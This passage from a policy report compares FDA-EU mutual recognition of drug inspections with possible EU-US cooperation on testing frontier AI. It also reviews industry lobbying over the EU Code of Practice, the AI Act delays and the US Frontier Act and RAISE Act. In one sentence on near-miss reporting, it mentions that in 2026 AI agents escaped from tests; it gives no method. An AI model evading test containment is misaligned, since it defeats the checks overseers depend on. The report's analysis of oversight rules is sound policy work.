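The incentives changed as drug production spread to countries such as China and India, where the FDA needed more inspectors. In 2012 Congress explicitly allowed the agency to rely on inspections by foreign authorities it had found capable. The same law let it share some trade secrets with foreign governments under strict conditions. From 2014 FDA staff watched EU inspectorates audit one another, so that the agency could judge both how inspectors worked and what the rules required.

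The two sides replaced the drug annex on 1 March 2017. They then went through these steps:

1. The EU assessed the FDA as a single authority and confirmed in June 2017 that it was capable.
2. In August 2017 the two sides signed a commitment that let the FDA share full inspection reports, including trade secrets.
3. The FDA assessed the EU authorities country by country, examining their laws, their protections against conflicts of interest and samples of their inspection reports.
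4. Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with eight countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The FDA had recognized 20 by the end of 2018.
5. It recognized the last of the 28, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline in the new annex.

The agreement took 21 years to go from signature to full operation, though only seven of those came after the act of Congress. Since July 2019, EU importers have also been able to skip retesting batches of American-made medicine that the manufacturer has already tested in the United States.

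Each side gave up less than the term "mutual recognition" might suggest. The FDA and the EU authorities still apply their own manufacturing rules and decide separately which drugs to approve. A regulator that receives a foreign inspection report draws its own conclusions and can block a factory's products. It can also send its own inspectors if it sees a reason to, and suspend its recognition of an authority whose work gets worse. The annex initially left out vaccines and medicines made from human plasma so the regulators could start with easier products.

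### Would it work for frontier models?

Under an equivalent agreement for frontier AI, the AI Office would accept CAISI's evaluation of a model in place of one that EU rules require, and an American authority would do the same for EU evaluations. Most of the conditions that made the drug agreement possible don't yet exist for AI.

| Condition | Drug factories | Frontier models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
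| Both sides require the check | Met | Not met: the AI Act requires evaluation, but US federal testing is voluntary |
| Both publish comparable standards | Met | Not met: the EU publishes its Code, but the White House keeps its framework secret |
| The law lets each rely on foreign results | Met, for the FDA since 2012 | Partly met: the AI Office can use a foreign test as evidence, but no US statute covers the subject |
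| Each has vetted the other's inspectors | Met between 2014 and 2019 | Not met: the two bodies have not published a test that both ran |
| They can exchange confidential findings | Met in August 2017 | Partly met: Article 78 of the AI Act allows an arrangement, but American secrecy rules stand in the way |
| Each can still check for itself | Met | Could be met: the AI Office would keep its power to evaluate models |

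The first two failures matter most. In a mutual recognition agreement, each side spares the other's companies from having to repeat a test. US federal law does not require testing of frontier models, so the US has no test to waive for a European developer such as Mistral. The EU would make a concession and get only information in return. That information might be valuable, but the AI Office could seek it without a treaty.

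The lack of a published American standard is just as serious. Officials have to compare what two inspection systems check before they can find them equivalent. The White House framework is classified, and the public guidance that CAISI helped the International Network write leaves out tests of agents. European officials couldn't declare an unseen test equivalent to the Code's requirements on biological weapons or loss of control.

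Frontier AI has one advantage over drugs in that an American agency would have to vet only one European authority. The FDA had to assess 28 countries, but the AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. If Congress passed a testing law in 2027 and recognition then took as long as it did for drugs, it would be complete in 2034. Having a single European authority could make it much quicker, though the agencies would have to keep repeating the assessment as testing methods changed.

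The drug agreement covers factory inspections and leaves each regulator to decide whether to approve a drug. A frontier AI agreement could likewise cover the competence of a testing body and the quality of its methods, and leave each government to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. American and European officials could trust the same laboratory even if they never agree on how much risk is acceptable.

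#### The telecommunications route

The telecommunications annex of the 1998 agreement avoids the problem of missing American rules. An American laboratory tests a radio device against European requirements and the EU accepts the result, so the United States doesn't need an equivalent law. NIST already runs the program through which American laboratories apply to do this testing.

DIGITALEUROPE wants to use this annex as the first trial of the cybersecurity agreement. Officials would choose product categories, compare the two sides' requirements and identify which test results companies could reuse. The trial has a loose deadline of 11 December 2027, when a broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, replaces the EU's current cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment. DIGITALEUROPE represents companies that would save money on testing, but its proposal is suitably narrow.

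Mutual recognition would add less for frontier models than it first appears to. The Code of Practice already lets a developer hire a qualified outside evaluator from any country, so an American laboratory can test a model for EU purposes today. An agreement could add a shared procedure for deciding who is qualified. The Code excuses a developer that tried and failed to find a suitable evaluator, and a joint list of approved laboratories would make that excuse harder to use.

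A cybersecurity agreement could naturally cover the AI Act's requirement that frontier developers protect their models against theft and attack. Checking how well a company guards its model weights is mostly ordinary security work, and both governments want to keep those weights from criminals and hostile states. The EU could accept a security audit by an approved American firm without the two sides having to agree on how dangerous the model is. Negotiators would have to add this requirement, since current plans concern connected consumer products.

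### A working group, and the fear of bargaining

The German Marshall Fund has proposed a working group on AI export control disputes, anchored in the cybersecurity agreement. This would be less demanding than mutual recognition of model tests. Existing export control groups decide by consensus and update their lists slowly, so they can't keep up with new models. The fund argues that Washington has its own reasons to take part, because controls on frontier AI wouldn't be credible without allies that supply essential parts of the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML, for example, leads the world in machines for making advanced chips.

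The June ban on Anthropic's models is good evidence for the proposal. European officials had to raise it in Washington after the fact, and a standing group could at least have given them someone to call that evening. The group could also include the relevant American officials, since the Commerce Department both controls exports and houses CAISI.

The weak part of the fund's proposal is tying the working group to the cybersecurity agreement, which does not exist. A group that waited for it might never meet. Even if negotiators finished the agreement, it would cover the acceptance of test results, which has little to do with whether Commerce may cut off a foreign customer. The fund also suggests drawing on Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. The EU joined it in June 2026, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), so officials would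 at least have an existing forum.

The more serious objection is that a group attached to a trade deal could turn safety rules into bargaining chips. The Commission might delay an investigation of an American developer in return for lower steel tariffs, or accept a thin Model Report in return for access to a restricted model. GPPi expects any US administration to use advanced technology "as a carrot and stick" while American companies keep their lead, and thinks Washington could make access to restricted AI conditional on buying other American products. Calcara thinks such bargaining is already happening and attributes the EU's promised chip purchases to its wish to avoid higher tariffs and export controls.

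The fear is reasonable given how Washington has acted since Turnberry. It has tied steel tariffs to DMA enforcement. In August 2026 it also cited the EU's Turnberry pledges when it pressed for weaker rules on companies' supply chains, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). It could use a vague promise about AI in a similar way, and tariff negotiations would be a natural occasion to do so. In *Turnberry enters year two as EU-US trade talks move beyond tariffs*, Kroet and Pandiello (2026) report that Brussels wants lower tariffs on €150 billion of exports, and they expect Washington to ask for changes to EU technology rules in return.

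The risk is greater because the Commission both negotiates trade and enforces the AI Act, whereas the FDA had no tariffs to bargain over when it assessed European inspectors. In June the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, would lead talks with Washington about the EU's digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026).

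Still, the evidence doesn't show the EU trading away its digital laws. The Commission fined Google in July, in the middle of the tariff talks, knowing that Trump had threatened to retaliate. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* recalls that von der Leyen had promised in 2025 that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations". A quiet deal is also unlikely to change the text of the AI Act, because the Parliament and the member states would have to approve an amendment. It could more easily affect enforcement, because the Commission has wide discretion over when to open a case and how large a fine to impose, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a trade concession had influenced either decision.

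A working group could reduce this danger if its founding document excluded tariffs and open enforcement cases from its scope, and technical officials rather than trade negotiators ran it. DIGITALEUROPE recommends "institutional firebreaks" so that disputes over digital policy don't hold up work on cybersecurity. The same separation would protect the AI Office from pressure to make concessions.

The 2023 working arrangement between ENISA and CISA, the EU and US cybersecurity agencies, is a better basis for cooperation than the unfinished trade agreement. It covers sharing good practice and information about threats, and it is not tied to tariffs. The agencies could add frontier AI to their agenda without a new treaty, but they would have to involve the AI Office and the Commerce Department, because neither ENISA nor CISA regulates models or controls exports.

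Such a group might get less attention from senior politicians than one attached to a trade deal, which matters because the Trade and Technology Council lapsed when ministers lost interest. Goodwill is also scarce. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott 2026) finds that political hostility now obstructs cooperation even on technical subjects where the two sides' policies are moving closer, and traces much of the European distrust to Trump's attempt to take Greenland in early 2026. Cybersecurity specialists on the two sides still trust one another more than their governments do, which is a good reason to let them start.

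## Company lobbying over the EU code and the AI Act's delays

Companies had been trying to change the draft Code of Practice for months by the time the US government wrote to the European Commission opposing it in April 2025. Companies also asked for a pause in the AI Act itself, and in 2026 the EU postponed part of it. They got some of what they wanted on frontier models. Revisions to the Code removed discrimination from the list of mandatory risks, let developers publish less and let them send their main report to the AI Office later. But the Code kept outside evaluation, and the postponement did not change the duties for frontier models.

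### Who could talk to the drafters

The AI Office chose 13 outside experts to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) records 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

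Model developers also had private workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that 15 of the reported invitees, nearly half, were American companies. About 350 other organizations could attend only larger online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

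In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. They did outnumber developers, but developers could argue their case to the drafters in workshops, while most other participants couldn't unmute themselves.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and several of its sources are anonymous. But it also quotes lobby papers that companies sent to governments, which are better evidence than the interviews. Civil society groups were also less united than its investigation suggests. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some groups accused the AI Office of favoring American companies, while others praised the open process but found it too fast and too technical to follow.

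The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Another consultant, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and summarized written comments, which gave them some opportunity to shape what the drafters read. Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify any provision that they changed.

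In October 2025 the same two groups added up what companies and trade associations had declared in the EU's Transparency Register. They found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023, and had about 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699. Meta declared the most, at €10 million. Organizations report these figures themselves and don't break them down by law, so the figures don't show how much was spent on the Code rather than on platform, antitrust or privacy rules.

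### What changed from draft to draft

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) was short and full of open questions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was much more detailed and explained what respondents had asked for and what the drafters had changed as a result.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
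|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every developer must assess | Six | Five | Four |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add risk or the developer lacks expertise | Required, with two exceptions |
| Model Report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Same, but a system card can replace a report | Summaries, where necessary |
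| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Same | Report within 2 to 15 days |
| Near misses | Report to the AI Office | Reporting encouraged | May require an updated Model Report |

#### The list of risks

The first draft's six risks were cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The drafters cut the list to five by moving automated AI research under loss of human oversight, which lost nothing important. The third draft's cut to four was more controversial. It moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of risks that developers need to consider only in some circumstances.

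Google and Microsoft had both asked for this in identical wording. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), legislators who had negotiated the AI Act called it "dangerous, undemocratic" for the Code to make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. A coalition of campaign groups made a similar protest about child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Neither letter got these risks onto the final mandatory list.

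Even if the shorter list does less to protect people from discrimination, it makes cooperation with the United States easier because it is closer to the list of risks in California's SB 53.

#### Outside evaluation

Some respondents wanted stricter requirements for outside testing than the first draft's, and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Developers told the drafters that there were too few qualified evaluators and that mandatory tests could turn into a system of government approval. The second draft therefore required outside assessment of a risk only if the developer couldn't show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on sale, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself.

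The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found the safeguards in the third draft "considerably diluted" since the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The final Code kept the requirement for such assessment.

The experts drafting Europe's rules also left room for American evaluators. They wrote in the second draft that government bodies in different countries might recognize each other's assessments, and that an assessor need not be based in the EU. So at that stage they thought some form of mutual recognition was possible without a trade agreement.

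#### Reports and incidents

The first draft would have given the AI Office each Model Report before the developer decided to release the model. Developers worried that this implied they needed approval, so the drafters moved the deadline to the day of release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks early. This was probably the most important change for cooperation with the United States. It helps explain the American head start in developer B's case.

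Developers also said that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The second draft allowed them to publish a system card instead, and the final Code asks only for summaries, and only where publication is necessary to deal with systemic risk. American companies lobbied to soften the Code, but California now requires more publication than the Code does, which makes the complaint look weaker.

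The first draft of the code required companies to report near misses, but the second only encouraged them to. The drafters explained that the first draft had been inconsistent on the point. They recorded no demand from companies to drop the duty, and respondents were positive about incident reporting in general. A duty to report near misses would have been useful in 2026, when agents escaped from tests and lawyers argued over whether anything "serious" had happened. For incidents that do count as serious, the drafters tightened the rules by replacing "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines.

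### Did lobbying cause the changes?

The drafters read hundreds of comments and had their own legal reasons for making changes, so a change that follows a company's request may have another cause. The strongest evidence of company influence is in the drafters' notes in the second draft, where they attribute the later deadline for Model Reports and the easier publication rule to concerns raised by developers. There is little doubt that lobbying worked on those two points.

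The case is weaker for discrimination. Identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or copied from the same trade association, but it doesn't show why the drafters agreed. The drafters had a respectable legal reason to agree, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a much simpler model can also discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition also mentions fundamental rights, and the legislators who negotiated it insisted that they had meant assessment of such risks to be mandatory. The drafters could have decided either way, and lobbying probably swayed them.

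Companies also asked for things they didn't get. The German parliament's lobby register contains two unsigned industry papers on the second draft. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* argues that mandatory third-party assessments contradict the AI Act's risk-based approach and could expose intellectual property. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objects to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, engineering help and computing budgets. It also asks the drafters to drop six-monthly reviews of whether a developer has an adequate framework and follows it.

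The final Code kept provisions for outside evaluation, free access for some evaluators and, in most cases, updates every six months on the most capable models. If privileged access had reliably given companies what they wanted, these provisions would have been among the first removed.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that near the end of the process, the Commission gave large developers another advantage by showing the latest text only to a few leading American companies. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a group that favors strong rules. They argued that officials had come to measure the Code's success by who signed it, so companies could demand changes by threatening not to sign. But they also pointed out that the Commission could give the Code general validity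 without those signatures, so its bargaining position was stronger than its behavior suggested.

#### The companies' reply

The companies say that the drafts were unworkable and that they know best how to test their own models. Some of their examples are convincing. According to one of the papers in the German register, developers would have had to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on certain kinds of risk assessment, which could discourage them from automating the work. It also says that a developer can't test its model in every present and future product built with it.

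The drafters accepted several objections of this kind. They dropped numerical performance indicators from the third draft. They had already removed a rule requiring companies to give the AI Office the same report they used internally, after respondents warned that lawyers would start vetting staff research on risks before it began. That rule could have made companies less safe, and their employees were well placed to notice the problem.

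Technical knowledge is a weaker argument for making the assessment of discrimination risks optional or for publishing less, since those are mostly judgments about what the public is owed. It is also doubtful that the Code is too expensive for frontier developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time, and that testing and reporting would cost a small fraction of what those companies spend on computing power for training.

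Relying on companies' expertise had a drawback, though. The institute found that the third draft drew largely on what developers already did or had promised to do. Such a code holds every signatory to a common standard but requires little more of the most careful developers.

### The American government's letter

*US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) broke the news on 25 April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission and several European governments a letter criticizing the Code. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the mission called the Code excessively burdensome, opposed adopting it as drafted, and wanted the EU to address US concerns or suspend the rollout of the whole AI Act.

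American business had said much the same. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the first draft "deeply flawed" and warned that it would burden American companies disproportionately.

The letter isn't public, and Bloomberg's account of its demands relies on an unnamed source, so outsiders can't compare it with the final text line by line, as they can with the companies' papers. MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reported that a leading AI scientist advised the drafters to treat the US critique as useful suggestions, and they may have adopted some of them.

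Washington did not get its largest demands. The Commission did not back down (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*), and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025. The Code came out on 10 July, more than two months late. An official told Euronews (2025) that participants had asked for more time to comment. That explanation is plausible, although the letter would not have encouraged officials to hurry.

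### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Meta refused, arguing that signing would hold back new technology and accusing Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI". Its global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had already ruled out signing in February, when the text was far from finished, so the final wording can't have been the only reason. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show the AI Office by other means that it does.

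Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. This fits a nonprofit representative's remark to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. American and European officials would do better to keep copyright out of their cooperation on catastrophic risk.

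The number of full signatories has since fallen from 28, in an earlier version of the European Commission's list, to 21 on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by September 2026. Eight names were no longer listed and one had been added. xAI was still signed up to just the one chapter, and Meta was still absent. The Commission gives no reason for the changes there, but the eight were little-known organizations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and none of them builds frontier models.

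A bigger gap is that neither list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three of China's leading developers. American companies can fairly complain that they have accepted detailed commitments their Chinese competitors haven't, even though the AI Act itself binds both in the European market.

Companies that signed the Code also have a continuing say in how it works, through a taskforce they set up to help apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which gives the regulator a convenient place to settle technical questions, such as how to count refusals in a test. The taskforce could also recreate the unequal access of the drafting stage if other experts never see what its members discuss.

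### The campaign for a pause

European companies led the public campaign to delay the AI Act. In early July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The pause would cover general-purpose models as well as "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. Chatham House said European industry had sent a clear message that the Act and its Code went too far.

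Most of these companies use AI or build it into products and don't train frontier models, so their main worry was probably the rules for high-risk systems. Mistral, which does train them, was an exception. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier that year that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. He signed the letter anyway, and Mistral then signed the Code.

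The Commission refused to delay anything that month (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But in November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems in a package called the Digital Omnibus, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The resulting regulation amended the AI Act in July 2026.

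| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

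The 16-month delay for hiring and credit systems postpones, among other things, the duty of some organizations to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using high-risk systems. Uuk notes that this duty now begins in December 2027. For frontier models, developers get extra time only under the original Act, which gives them until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

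Lobbying and late standards both help explain the postponement, and their effects are hard to separate. Companies had asked for a delay, and the missing standards gave the Commission a reason to grant one without appearing to give in to them. That reason was much weaker for frontier developers, because the Code already explained how to comply. Their duties had also taken effect before the Commission made its proposal, so a pause would have meant suspending rules that most large American developers had just promised to follow.

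The AI Office also faces organized pressure to enforce the rules strictly. Uuk reports that in November 2026, The Future Society and two other groups wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked the EU to enforce the frontier rules in full, if necessary by fining developers or removing models from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to check claims about computing power and test results. CAISI has tested many of the same companies' models before release, so its results would be an obvious place to start if the US government and the developers agreed to share them.

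## Company lobbying over American AI law

Much of the lobbying over AI law in the United States has been about whether the states or the federal government may write the rules, whereas companies in Brussels lobbied over the wording of rules that the EU had already decided to adopt. Developers and their investors generally want one national law instead of many state laws. Congress has not passed one, so the EU's AI Office still has no federal counterpart that enforces a frontier AI law.

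### From a moratorium to the Frontier Act

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, as Dayen reported for The American Prospect in December. The ten-year version would have blocked state regulation and created no federal safety rules, which made it easy to oppose.

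Trump turned that month to an executive order, which sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. According to the German Marshall Fund, the task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument is the greater threat to the frontier laws, which consist largely of compulsory disclosure. The order also outlines limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks after the order, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026.

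In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The proposal would have let states keep general laws against fraud and for the protection of consumers and children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Congress then began to combine preemption with federal duties. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted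 narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the Frontier Act, which covers only frontier models, with Trahan among its five cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the president's unchecked power over models.

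In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill, which would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, the developer could challenge the decision in court, and federal law would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) took these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, and the senators had not published any text.

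None of these proposals had become law by early December. Trahan released a summary of an updated Frontier Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Unfinished bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What the Frontier Act would offer Europe

The July version of the bill sorts developers into tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the thresholds, which apply to a company and its affiliates combined over the previous 36 months.

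| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

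The bill would bring American law closer to the EU's Code of Practice in several places where SB 53 falls short. It would count a model's help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk even if a person directs the attack. Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. The outside verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois audit does not do.

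A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The developer could challenge an order in court. The secretary's power would cover unreleased models, which the AI Office has little power over.

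The bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules, license verifiers and receive incident reports. As a regulator, this official could receive confidential reports from the Commission much more easily than CAISI can. Mutual recognition would become more realistic too, because the United States would have a compulsory assessment and published standards for the EU to examine. The bill still wouldn't give American officials an explicit way to send incident reports abroad. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) limits access to people with "a specific need to know", so Congress should add a clause on foreign regulators.

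The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A company like developer B that went 150 days without filing a required report could owe $150 million, which is also its maximum fine under the AI Act.

In return, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override existing duties. Europe could lose access to reports from New York, which has unusually broad power to share them with other governments. A single federal regulator would probably be worth that loss if the administration enforced the law. The bill partly guards against weak enforcement by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports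 and sue developers.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if lawmakers promise to amend it afterward, so a strong bill can change after the legislature has passed it. The legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025. On 9 December, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly sent back a version that crossed out the whole text and replaced it with language from SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites two people who had seen that version. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also reported that the new language was taken nearly verbatim from SB 53.

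According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she got the new text. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, negotiated a compromise that saved a few of the original provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December and the amended version the following March.

The table compares the passed bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with SB 53 and the final law. The last column is based on the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

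| Provision | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if training compute cost over $5 million | No special rule | Same as SB 53 |
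| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 or more | More than 50 | Same as SB 53 |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Same as SB 53 |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | Same as SB 53 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
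| Regulator's power to add reporting duties | No | No | Yes |

The final law follows SB 53 in six of these nine rows. Some of the borrowed text, such as the lower casualty figure and the report on each model, made the law stricter. But losing the release ban outweighs those gains, because a New York developer whose own tests show an unreasonable risk can now publish the results and release the model anyway.

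Some accounts exaggerate what the governor removed. Cooley lists a yearly audit and whistleblower protections among the removed provisions, but lawmakers had cut both from the bill before the final vote.

#### Who wanted the changes

Hochul asked for the changes herself. Her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), said the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a fair objection to a term like "unreasonable risk", but it doesn't explain the lower fines.

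The industry had worked hard for a weaker law. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Lapowsky reports that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. According to Dayen, the trade association Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, held fundraisers for Hochul. In the week of the governor's rewrite, the campaign group Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

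It is harder to show that any of this changed her mind. Supporters of the bill also courted her, and Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed, as a "gut reaction", that the campaign group had scared her.

The sources also disagree about what Tech:NYC wanted. Dayen writes that it wanted the bill to be closer to California's law. Lapowsky's sources say it preferred some of the original wording and that Hochul went further than it had asked. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California, so the association was at least content with the result. Lobbying probably helped bring about that alignment, and Hochul also had a ready-made alternative in SB 53, which another Democratic governor had already signed.

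### Does a uniform American standard help Europe?

According to San Francisco Public Press, SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, softened the bill after technology lobbyists complained about early drafts. CSIS reports that California's legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text. New York therefore copied a law that had already lost some of its stronger provisions. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other state bills quickly became more like it after it became law.

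Companies wanted uniform rules, and the resulting changes to New York's bill made it easier for an American company to comply in both New York and California. The changes also moved New York's law further from the EU's in several respects. The bill that the legislature passed would have forbidden the release of a model with unreasonable risks, much as the Code of Practice does. It also applied regardless of a company's revenue, as the AI Act does, and covered thefts of model weights even if no one had yet been hurt.

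A uniform text still has some value for Europe, because if the AI Office learns how one state's framework and transparency report work, it understands the other states' too. CSIS attributes the existing overlap between the state laws and the EU Code mainly to the same companies, researchers and campaigners working on both sides of the Atlantic, and doubts that Europe simply exported its rules. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported an earlier California bill before he helped write the Code.

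CSIS also warns that the most widely accepted measures are only the minimum that all sides can agree on. One of Lapowsky's sources feared that SB 53, which was meant to set a minimum standard, would become the maximum.

That has not happened so far. Illinois kept its audit. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the Great American AI Act started with California's 15 days for reporting incidents, and its successor, the Frontier Act, moved to 72 hours. The federal bill also has a yearly audit like the Illinois one and a register of developers like New York's. The provisions that Bores saved therefore mattered beyond New York. A uniform standard can rise if one state enacts something stricter and others copy it, but preemption would stop states from going first. If Congress preempts state laws, it should set the federal standard at least as high as the strictest of them and let the regulator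 raise it.

### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their backers entered the 2026 elections with far more money than they had spent on state bills. The figures below show what each side had raised or promised by early 2026, not what it had spent by election day.

| Group | Main backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
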